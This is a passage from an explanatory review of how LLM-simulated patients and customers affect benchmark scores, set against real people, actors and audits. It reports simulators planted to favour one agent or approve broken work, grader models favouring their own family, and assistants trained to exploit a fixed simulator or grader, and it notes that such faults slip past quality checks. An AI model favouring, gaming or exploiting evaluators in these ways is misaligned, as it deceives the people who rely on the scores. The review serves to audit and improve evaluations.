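How the case is given to the simulated patient also matters. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested an automated interviewer that rates depression on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about nine symptoms. Some simulated patients received a real person's symptom profile, and others were told how severe their depression was. The interviewer placed 42% to 61% of the patients with a real profile in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those told a severity.

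The simulated patients given a severity level mostly came across as too ill. When told their depression was mild to moderately severe, they ended up in a higher severity band in at least 99% of interviews. Only those told it was severe were placed correctly. The same interviewer did about twice as well when the patients received a real profile, but a builder who saw only the low score might blame the interviewer.

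### Why the studies disagree

The type of answer doesn't explain the difference. The MIND and referral studies both use fixed lists of answers, which could hide the patient's influence because a doctor can guess from the list, but only the referral study found large interaction effects. MedRoundsQA requires a diagnosis in the doctor's own words and found almost no effect.

The similarity of the simulators doesn't explain why the effect varies between studies either. The MedRoundsQA and referral swaps both compared GPT-4o with a version of DeepSeek-Chat, but the difference was 1 point in MedRoundsQA and up to 18 in the referral study. The interaction effects in MIND were tiny, even though its three simulated patients came from different developers and included an old 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

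The choice of doctor explains more. MedRoundsQA tested only GPT-4o in its swap. In the referral study, GPT-4o's accuracy as a doctor also changed by less than 2 points on both lists, while Gemma's changed by 14 to 18 points. If Liu and colleagues had tested only GPT-4o, their result would have looked much like MedRoundsQA's. As in the customer-service tests, one doctor's stable score is poor evidence that other doctors' scores will be stable.

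A doctor's score may also be stable because the doctor ignores what the simulator supplies. Zhu and colleagues found a clear example with simulated laboratory results instead of a simulated patient. A diagnostic agent built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 20.7% of cases with real results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none, so the similar scores with real and simulated results aren't good evidence that the simulator works well. They recommend checking that an agent uses the simulated results before drawing conclusions about the simulator. The equivalent check for a simulated patient is to have the doctor diagnose from the opening information alone. If its score hardly falls, swapping the simulator can't show much.

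Strict instructions probably reduce the differences between patient models. MedRoundsQA restricts the patient to the record and forbids mentioning anything the doctor hasn't asked about, and Li and colleagues forbid symptoms from outside the profile. The patient prompt in the referral study contains the complaint, the medical history and an instruction to respond to the doctor, but no rule against volunteering or inventing details. Changing the patient model had small effects in the two studies with strict rules and large effects in the referral study. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the three studies differ in many other ways.

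Strict rules also have a limit. In *The Average Patient*, the interviewer's record of which symptoms a patient had matched the real profile 96% to 98% of the time, so the patients had evidently passed on those facts well. But among the patients with real profiles, the share placed in the correct severity band varied between 42% and 61%. A patient's record can specify whether the patient sleeps badly, but the model playing the patient still has to convey how badly, and models may do this differently.

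Sample size matters most for MedRoundsQA. Its patient swap could have missed a moderate effect even for GPT-4o, and it would have been even less able to detect an interaction effect, which requires comparing two changes. If a new patient changes the outcome of one case in five for each of two doctors, the difference between the doctors' changes has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.7 with all 1,387.

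The full set would therefore be large enough to detect an interaction of about 3.5 points. Two doctors and two patients would require 5,548 consultations, and running them under both strict and loose instructions would double that. The doctors should include a weak model and a strong one, and at least one should come from a different model family than either patient.

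## Comparing simulators with real people

Swapping simulators can show that a score depends on the simulator, but not which simulator gives the more realistic score. To find that out, researchers have to replace the simulator with real people.

### The same medical scenarios with people and with GPT-4o

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms and history, chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The trial had ten scenarios and collected 600 responses from each group.

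The team then replaced the participants with a simulated patient, also GPT-4o, which they told to act as though it had no medical knowledge. They ran each scenario ten times with each assistant, for 300 conversations in all. They used one simulator throughout so that the patients "would be identical", which is the usual reason for fixing a simulator.

| Who answered | Right level of care | At least one relevant condition |
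|---|---|---|
| The assistants alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using the assistants | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People using the assistants | At most 44.2% | At most 34.5% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with an assistant, and named a relevant condition more often.

In 16 of 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message left out information the assistant needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. People also overlooked good suggestions. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people named one in their answers.

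In a diagnostic benchmark only the first loss matters, because the evaluated model gives the diagnosis itself. That loss is still large, a drop from 95% with the full scenario to about 69% in conversation. A real patient with a cough may not mention his blood-pressure tablets because he doesn't suspect they are the cause, whereas a simulator's case file lists them.

The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right level of care either all ten times or never. Ten repeats therefore provided little more information than one. The published margin of error for the 57.3% is 5.6 points, calculated as if all 300 conversations were independent. If the scenarios are meant as a sample of medical problems in general, a margin of about 18 points is more realistic.

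Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated accuracy predicted human accuracy from one scenario to the next, by fitting a straight line for each assistant. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario with 10 points higher simulated accuracy also had 10 points higher human accuracy. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of which scenarios people would find hard.

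The slopes for the level of care are harder to interpret. Since nearly all the simulated results were 0% or 100%, a slope of 1 would require that people, too, either all got a scenario right or all got it wrong. A slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 points better in scenarios that the simulated patient always got right than in those it always got wrong. That difference would be useful if it were reliable, but with ten scenarios per assistant the margin of error is 0.25, and for Command R+ it is larger than the slope.

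The team added the simulation after preregistering the human trial, so this part is less protected against choices made after seeing the results. The models date from 2024, and a newer simulator might predict people better, but only another comparison with people could show that.

### Customers who make the job easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a similar comparison in customer service. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent in the main comparison. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the team could also measure how much the groups differed from each other.

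The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates up to 77.8%. The table compares people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
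| changed approach or asked for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name, a postcode and if possible an order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators give agents an "easy mode". This is a plausible explanation for the higher success rates, but they didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so the study can't show which differences matter. They also tested, on 50 tasks, a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The average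 gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

These figures may understate the difference between people and simulators. The team kept only the human conversations that a GPT-5 grader accepted as good role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, the grader rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the remaining conversations would make people look more like simulators than they are.

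People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Customers can misjudge success because they may not notice an incorrect change to an order. Still, making the simulated customer realistic would not by itself make the benchmark's score match customers' experience.

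### Open-weight and hosted simulators

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four scores measure behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The table shows the index and the average gap in success rates for some of the 31 simulators.

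| Customer | Weights | Similarity to people | Gap in success rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | – | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 69.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 64.6 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 60.3 | 8.1 |

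The open-weight simulators did at least as well as the closed ones. The nine general-purpose open models averaged 68.8, the 18 closed models averaged 66.3, and an open model scored highest. A builder who chooses a local model therefore doesn't seem to give up realism, at least among these models, but has to choose carefully. Every simulator was far less similar to people than another group of people was.

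General ability is a poor guide to that choice. More capable models resembled people more closely in the GPT family, but not reliably in the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat a Llama model ten times its size. Four small models trained to imitate people scored only 47 to 67. The agent did worse with these models than with people, probably because the models had trouble following the task instructions.

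Behaving like people and predicting results with people are evidently different abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest similarity scores, yet its gap in success rates is the smallest of the 31 simulators and equal to the gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 behaved more like a person, but its gap is nine points larger, well above the uncertainty of one to three points in each gap.

Other researchers can reuse the human recordings, as *MIMESIS* (2026) does to score a newly trained simulator. Someone building a simulated customer on a fixed, locally run model could do the same without recruiting anyone. But the recordings can't show how people would interact with a different agent.

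### Differences between groups of people

An average over all users can hide how badly a simulator represents some of them. Seshadri and colleagues, who ran one of the swaps of simulated customers, also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to each attempt four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The team had chosen the tasks by running each candidate five times with a simulated customer and taking three at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%.

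The agent succeeded with 45.2% of the American participants' tasks, not far from the simulated average of 50%, but the errors at individual difficulty levels were larger and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On moderate tasks, where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 points. Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from selecting tasks that failed in every simulated run, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. This doesn't readily explain the 21-point error on the moderate tasks.

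The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average gap was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success rates remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because the team recruited by both race and dialect, the results can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

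Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries could easily be due to chance. The simulator's gap for Indian participants was 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English in the same age group.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the failures with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of those with people. This difference could affect rankings, because an agent that recovers well from customers' mistakes has less chance to show it with a simulator that makes fewer of them.

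### Actors and real patients

Simulated patients can be compared with trained actors or with actual patients, and the two set different standards. *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its simulator, EasyMED, with actors. EasyMED uses one model to sort the doctor's question into one of 31 types. It then looks up the matching fact in the case file, and a second model puts the fact into a patient's words.

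The team tested it on 58 cases from training books for standardised patients. Every simulator received the same recorded series of doctor's questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers on eight criteria. One criterion, controlled disclosure, measures whether the patient reveals only the information the doctor asked for.

| Patient | Overall score | Controlled disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Human standardised patients | 97.3 | 98.5 |
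| EasyMED | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 81.1 | 84.3 |

EasyMED nearly matched the actors, and choosing which fact to reveal separately from how to word it seems a good way to prevent premature disclosure. Among the models used on their own, DeepSeek-R1 did better than the hosted GPT-4o, and the smallest model was clearly the weakest. But because the questions were fixed in advance, an early disclosure couldn't change what the doctor asked next, whereas in a benchmark it would.

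Zhang and colleagues also had 14 medical students train for two weeks with EasyMED and two with human actors. Half started with EasyMED and half with the actors. In the first two weeks, exam scores rose by 15.5 points with EasyMED and 12.2 with actors. With seven students in each group, a difference of 3.3 points could easily be chance. EasyMED looks useful for teaching and costs about $0.73 a session, compared with $53 for an actor, but students' progress doesn't show whether it would rank doctor models correctly.

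Actors are also unusual patients, since they train to be consistent and to answer what the doctor asks. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, found that in 2,053 real conversations with a chatbot, patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls the clinical facts, the patient's emotional state, the conversational strategy and the style of communication. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

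The researchers then used five patient personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four language models judged urgency. A persona's communication style could significantly change the result. A benchmark with only one articulate, cooperative patient would miss this effect, even if it always used the same model to play the patient.

Passing for human is only indirect evidence that a simulator leads to the right benchmark scores, and so are the high marks that doctors gave PatientSim's Llama patient. A grader can find every reply believable without noticing that real patients would have left out the decisive fact.

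### Ranking models without resembling people

Defenders of simulators argue that a benchmark doesn't need a realistic patient if it ranks the evaluated models correctly. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) argue that a simulator for training a system should behave as people do, while one for evaluation should predict how well the system performs with people. In their experiments, the simulator that did better on one of these objectives sometimes did worse on the other.

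*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) adds that comparing two systems requires less accuracy than measuring how useful either one is. Its example is the standard test collections for search engines, whose lists of relevant documents are nearly always incomplete. The missing documents usually have little effect on which search engine scores higher.

A simulator ranks models correctly if, whenever model A does better than model B with people, A also does better with the simulator. An overly helpful simulated patient can meet this condition, as long as its effect on scores doesn't differ enough between models to reverse the order of any pair.

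Bernard and Balog show that a simulator can rank systems in the same order as people do and still misrepresent the gap between them. Suppose two systems score 0.1 and 0.2 with people. One simulator gives them 0.15 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.8. Both simulators get the order right, but the second would lead a buyer to think that a slightly better system is far superior.

The best support for the defence comes from search. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) used pinned open-weight models to simulate people looking for information. The simulator rated the passages that 12 search systems found, and the team compared the resulting ranking of the systems with one based on relevance judgments from NIST, the US standards agency. The two rankings agreed on about 55 of the 66 pairs of systems for the 2023 test collection, and on 63 for each of the next two years. Removing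 the simulated user's personal background didn't reduce the agreement. But among the six systems closest in quality, the two 2023 rankings agreed on only about 10 of 15 pairs.

This ranking depended on how well the simulator judged passages, not on what it said. A simulated patient's words determine what the doctor learns, so the result is better evidence for using a fixed model as a grader than as a simulated patient.

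The simulated user's messages did affect absolute scores. On the harder of two collections, real users' queries found nothing relevant in 86% of turns. An ordinary prompted simulator, whose queries were wordier, found something relevant in 57% of those turns. Zerhoudi and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on real users' messages, and its queries found something relevant in only 14% of them. No prompt they tried worked as well. A further advantage of open weights is that a builder with suitable human conversations can train the simulator and keep the resulting model.

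In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing, and compared people's ratings of the assistants with ratings from simulated conversations. With a basic simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the person it was replacing.

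These correlations are encouraging, but they overstate how well a new benchmark would do, because the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. Each correlation also covers 27 combinations of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, so part of it could reflect differences in problem difficulty. In the writing task, people rated all but two weak assistants about equally.

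In *EIBench*, which tests how models handle other people's emotions, the human judges' ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's. The two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other when self-scored models were excluded, so agreement between simulators can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Human judges seemed to give Gemini more credit for phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

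### Evidence that would support the defence

To show that a fixed patient simulator ranks doctor models correctly, researchers would need to test several models on the same cases, with both people and the simulator as the patient, and compare the two rankings. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which compares a simulator's ranking with one from human comparisons or an existing leaderboard. Here the reference ranking has to come from people, because a leaderboard built with another simulator might have the same errors.

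The trial by Bean and colleagues doesn't show whether simulators rank assistants as real people do. Its slopes compare scenarios rather than assistants, and when real people used the three assistants, all three came within about two points of the control group on the level of care, so there was no clear ranking for a simulator to reproduce. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues can't show this either, because each had people use only one agent.

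The models in such a test should include some that perform similarly, since almost any simulator can distinguish a very good model from a very bad one. Detecting small differences requires many human participants, however. If two models succeed with about 65% and 55% of users, a study needs roughly 370 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of 5 points, it needs about 1,500 with each.

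A test of six models with 370 conversations each would be slightly smaller than the British trial, which collected 2,400 responses and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all. Real patients would be much harder to recruit than volunteers reading a scenario. Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by using simulators for the broad comparison and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Builders who tune their simulator on human conversations should reserve conversations from different people for the final check. They should also report the models' ranking separately for each user group, and treat models as tied when the gap between them is smaller than the human check could detect.

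## Planted faults and the risks of sharing one simulator

If ten research groups compare the same two models, the average of their results is more reliable than any single result only if the groups make different mistakes. If all ten download the same simulated patient, and that patient happens to suit model A, all ten studies will favour A.

In the invented example used earlier, the choice of simulator alone made the difference between two models vary with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If ten studies each chose a simulator independently, the standard deviation of their average would fall to 4.2/√10, or about 1.3 points. It would stay at 4.2 if they all used the same simulator. Their results would also agree closely, so the shared error would look like a replicated finding.

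Agreement between studies can't reveal a fault in a simulator they share. Researchers can instead plant a known fault in a simulator and see whether the simulator then scores lower on the usual quality checks.

### Ten planted faults

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* reports such a test with simulated users who ask AI agents to make things like web apps, games and design files. The researchers started from real sessions. A model wrote a profile of each real user, covering the goal, requirements and writing style, and GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent. The researchers ran each session with normal instructions, as a control, and again with a planted fault. They tried ten faults:

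- **Unfair comparisons between agents.** The simulator favoured one chosen agent, or treated the real user's annoyance with the original agent as a permanent character trait.
- **Unrealistic behaviour in general.** It approved broken work, stopped too early, or stated all its requirements at the start.
- **Playing the wrong person.** It pursued a different goal, forgot its requirements, changed its writing style, switched language, or helped the agent debug its work.

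The researchers scored both versions with four existing sets of quality measures and counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set reliably scored the faulty version lower. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, which was built for coding agents, each detected six faults. VISTA, a general toolkit for simulated users, detected five. The similarity index that Zhou and colleagues developed for customer service detected none. It came close on two, scoring the control higher in 91% and 86% of samples, but detection required about 97.5%.

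None of the four sets detected favouritism, in which the simulator excused one chosen agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback. This substantially changed the agent's score and rank, but each conversation looked like an ordinary session with a satisfied user. The fault becomes obvious only when someone compares how the simulator treats different agents.

Some measures even gave higher scores to a simulator with a planted fault. When the fault was approving broken work, VISTA's best measure scored the faulty simulator higher in 99% of samples of 100 sessions.

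The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults. To check for favouritism, it first turns the simulated user's reactions into a score for each agent:

satisfaction = (acceptances + endings − corrections − rejections) / all classified reactions

It then ranks the agents by this score and compares the result with a reference ranking, such as one from real users. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of agents that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Favouritism lowered τ by 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.08. With SimulatorArena's agent ratings, τ fell by 0.03, but the interval just included zero, so the new suite's advantage on this fault was narrow.

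The new suite also works poorly when only some conversations are faulty. A clean set scored higher than a faulty one 99% of the time when all of the favoured agent's conversations were faulty, but only 55% of the time when a tenth were, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same team designed the faults and the suite, so the perfect detection score needs confirmation on faults someone else chose.

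The control simulator took more turns than real users did, which hid the fault of cutting its sessions short. The shorter sessions looked more realistic and raised some of the new suite's scores.

Reading transcripts didn't reliably reveal the faults either. Two people read pairs of conversations and tried to pick the faulty one in each pair. They were right 56% of the time overall and 53% of the time for favouritism, compared with 50% for guessing.

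For a simulated patient, the most relevant fault is stating everything at the start. The new suite's best measure scored the control higher than the faulty simulator in every sample of 100 sessions, but in only 80% of samples of ten. On single conversations, the suite's success rate was only 53%. A medical benchmark builder can run a more direct test because the case file lists the facts. They could instruct the simulated man with the cough to mention his tablets in his first reply, then check whether the benchmark's quality controls catch it. A second version could mention the tablets early only to doctors from one model family, to test for favouritism.

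Similar faults occur without being planted. In one ordinary session, the simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One delivered image files, and the other only written prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### The case file can matter more than the model

Studies that use different simulators may still share case files. Benchmark builders often write these files from hospital records after doctors have made the diagnosis, so the text may contain clues that nobody had when the patient arrived. Zhu and colleagues measured this problem in an audit called HINDAUDIT, using records from 27,489 emergency admissions.

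They first tested the common worry that a simulator given the diagnosis will reveal it. Five models generated laboratory results with and without the diagnosis in their instructions. A statistical program trained only on real results then tried to identify the disease from the simulated ones. Including the diagnosis made the disease at most 1.4 percentage points easier to identify.

The case text had a much larger effect. Four language models read different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

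| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information from arrival, such as the main complaint, vital signs and past illnesses | 25.4% |
| A benchmark-style summary that a language model wrote from the later record | 39.7% |
| The history in the hospital's discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from every text left the gaps unchanged. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools, which suggest bleeding in the gut), still gave strong clues. In a second group of 1,091 patients, for which the team had set its criteria in advance, the benchmark-style summary raised accuracy by 11 points instead of 14.

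These gaps are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. Some of the extra clues may have been available at the time, because the arrival information left out the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. For the man with the cough, the arrival note might contain only "cough for three months", while a file written later might include that it began soon after he started lisinopril. Any model playing the patient could pass that connection on if it followed the later file faithfully.

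The case text affected scores more than rankings. When six diagnostic agents could also order tests, the summary raised their accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.87, so only one of the 15 pairs of agents changed order. A shared case file can therefore exaggerate how well models diagnose patients without changing which one ranks first.

An exploratory result about the simulator suggested the opposite. The agent in the main test had largely ignored its laboratory results, so Zhu and colleagues also examined 175 cases in eight categories that doctors usually diagnose with such tests, and a larger agent that did use the results. The larger agent's accuracy was 4.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 7.4) when the simulator had the diagnosis and full history than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint.

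The simulator may have made the patients look too typical of their diseases. When given the full information, it replaced 61% of unexpectedly normal results with the abnormal ones doctors would expect, compared with 39% when given only the complaint and sex. The experiment can't separate the effects of the diagnosis and the history, and the team chose this subset after seeing that the main test was inconclusive. These results are still a good reason not to treat the 1.4-point result as proof that simulators are safe. The audit also didn't test conversation, so it can't show whether a simulated patient that knows its diagnosis, like the one in PatientSim, reveals it when speaking.

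### Favouring a model's own family

Favouritism can also arise without instructions if a grading model prefers answers from its own family. This is easy to measure incorrectly, because if Qwen's answers are the best, every fair grader will choose them often, including a fair Qwen grader.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Who Judges Matters* by comparing different graders' support for the same family's answers. They collected 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts, using four open-weight model families. Each grader compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, and no model graded its own answers. "Support" in the table is the share of these comparisons that a family won, counting ties as half. The last column shows the misleading measure, which compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others.

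| Family | Support from its own family's grader | Average support from the other graders | Favouritism, in points | Misleading measure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Qwen and Yi favoured their own families equally, but the misleading measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi fair. Familiar phrasing may partly explain why graders favour their own families. Each token of text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to that grader as text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

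Awuni and colleagues also found that replacing a balanced panel with a different mix of graders changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Favouritism doesn't explain all of this, because the graders were also unreliable and picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Newer graders may be more consistent.

Other studies disagree about which families favour themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) found favouritism among GPT and Claude graders but not among Llama or Mistral ones. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen grader was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other graders were. A builder therefore can't infer from results on another task that a family is fair, or biased by a known amount.

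Medical grading has the same problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked it, even without knowing which model had written it. Even Qwen did this, although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Graders also seemed to favour answers from their own model families, but that calculation included each grader's own answers, so it can't show whether a model favours other models in its family.

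The evidence on simulators is weaker. MIND's cross-family pairings showed almost no statistical interaction between the doctor and patient models. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) paired three simulated users with four assistants that offer help unprompted. It reports that users did not favour assistants running their own model, because all three accepted Claude's offers most often. This measure is again misleading, since Claude may simply be the best assistant. The gap between the most and least accepted assistants was about 26 points with a Claude user and only 6 with a Qwen user. Claude accepted far fewer offers overall as a user, so its strictness could explain the wider gap, but so could a preference for its own proposals.

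### Errors that different models share

Using several model families should reduce favouritism, but it won't remove mistakes that all of them make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, which supports mixing families. It was also higher between more accurate models, so mixing may help less as models improve.

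*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is less encouraging. It studied models that judge which of two answers people would prefer, and found that models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different, cheaper type of grader, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect disagreement among the human raters or conventions that the graders were never told.

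A simple formula shows what shared errors do to a panel. If the errors of any two simulators have a correlation of r, averaging n simulators is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three simulators are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of simulators could be worth more than two. The same applies to ten papers that each choose a different model, because their errors may still partly agree.

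### Training against the public patient

Publishing a simulator also lets developers train their models against it. In reinforcement learning, a model holds many conversations and receives a reward for each, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. If every conversation is with the same simulator, the model may adapt to that simulator's quirks instead of learning skills that work with people.

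In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping the training method and graders the same. One simulator was an open-weight Qwen model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages.

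The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards from it. But in a study with 283 people, it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1%. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators also did much worse when switched to the realistic one, while the reverse switch caused no such drop. In this experiment, testing with a second simulator exposed the same problem as testing with people.

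Setting a simulator's temperature to 0 helps others repeat a benchmark's results, but it may also make the simulator easier for developers to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The agent trained with the nearly deterministic customer earned higher rewards during training but got worse on τ²-Bench. The agent trained with the more varied customer maintained its performance.

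Developers can overfit to graders in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small Qwen graders eventually got almost the maximum score from them. Models whose training graders did not reason before judging scored poorly with a separate gpt-oss-120b grader. Models trained with reasoning graders did increasingly well with the separate grader, so a better grader can reduce this kind of overfitting.

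Training with one simulator doesn't always harm performance with others. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user. After four passes through the training data, agents did 3.9 and 8.8 points better with the simulator they had trained with, but after eight passes the advantage had reversed. These were single exploratory runs, so the change may be noise.

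*MIMESIS* trained an agent with its own simulator, a frozen model with 9 billion parameters. The agent did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators than an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. A fixed simulator can therefore teach skills that transfer. But because each agent trained with a single simulator, the comparison doesn't show how much either also learned to exploit its own.

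These researchers all trained against a simulator or grader on purpose. Their results show that a developer could inflate a benchmark score this way, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so with a published medical benchmark.

### Do open weights make this better or worse?

Open weights make both auditing and exploitation easier. Awuni and colleagues could measure how predictable an answer was to each grader because they ran the graders themselves and could read the token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues ran every model on their own server, so they could audit simulators on confidential hospital records without sending the text to an outside service. An outsider can also plant a fault in the exact model a benchmark uses and publish the result for others to check.

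A developer with the same files can privately run as many training conversations as its hardware allows. A hosted simulator makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it, as the agent trained with GPT-5.5 shows. If a benchmark names its hosted simulator and publishes the prompt, a developer can build a close copy of the patient. Keeping the weights closed therefore makes the benchmark much harder to audit and provides only limited protection. A better defence is to publish one simulator and keep another secret.

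### What the remedies cost

Builders can reduce the risks of a shared simulator in three main ways. Each affects how easily people can compare scores across models, laboratories or years.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use simulators from several families | Favouritism and other faults specific to one model | Errors that the families share | The average is comparable only with results from the same panel |
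| Keep one simulator secret | Training against the public simulator | Faults that both simulators share | Public scores stay comparable, but outsiders can't reproduce the secret ones |
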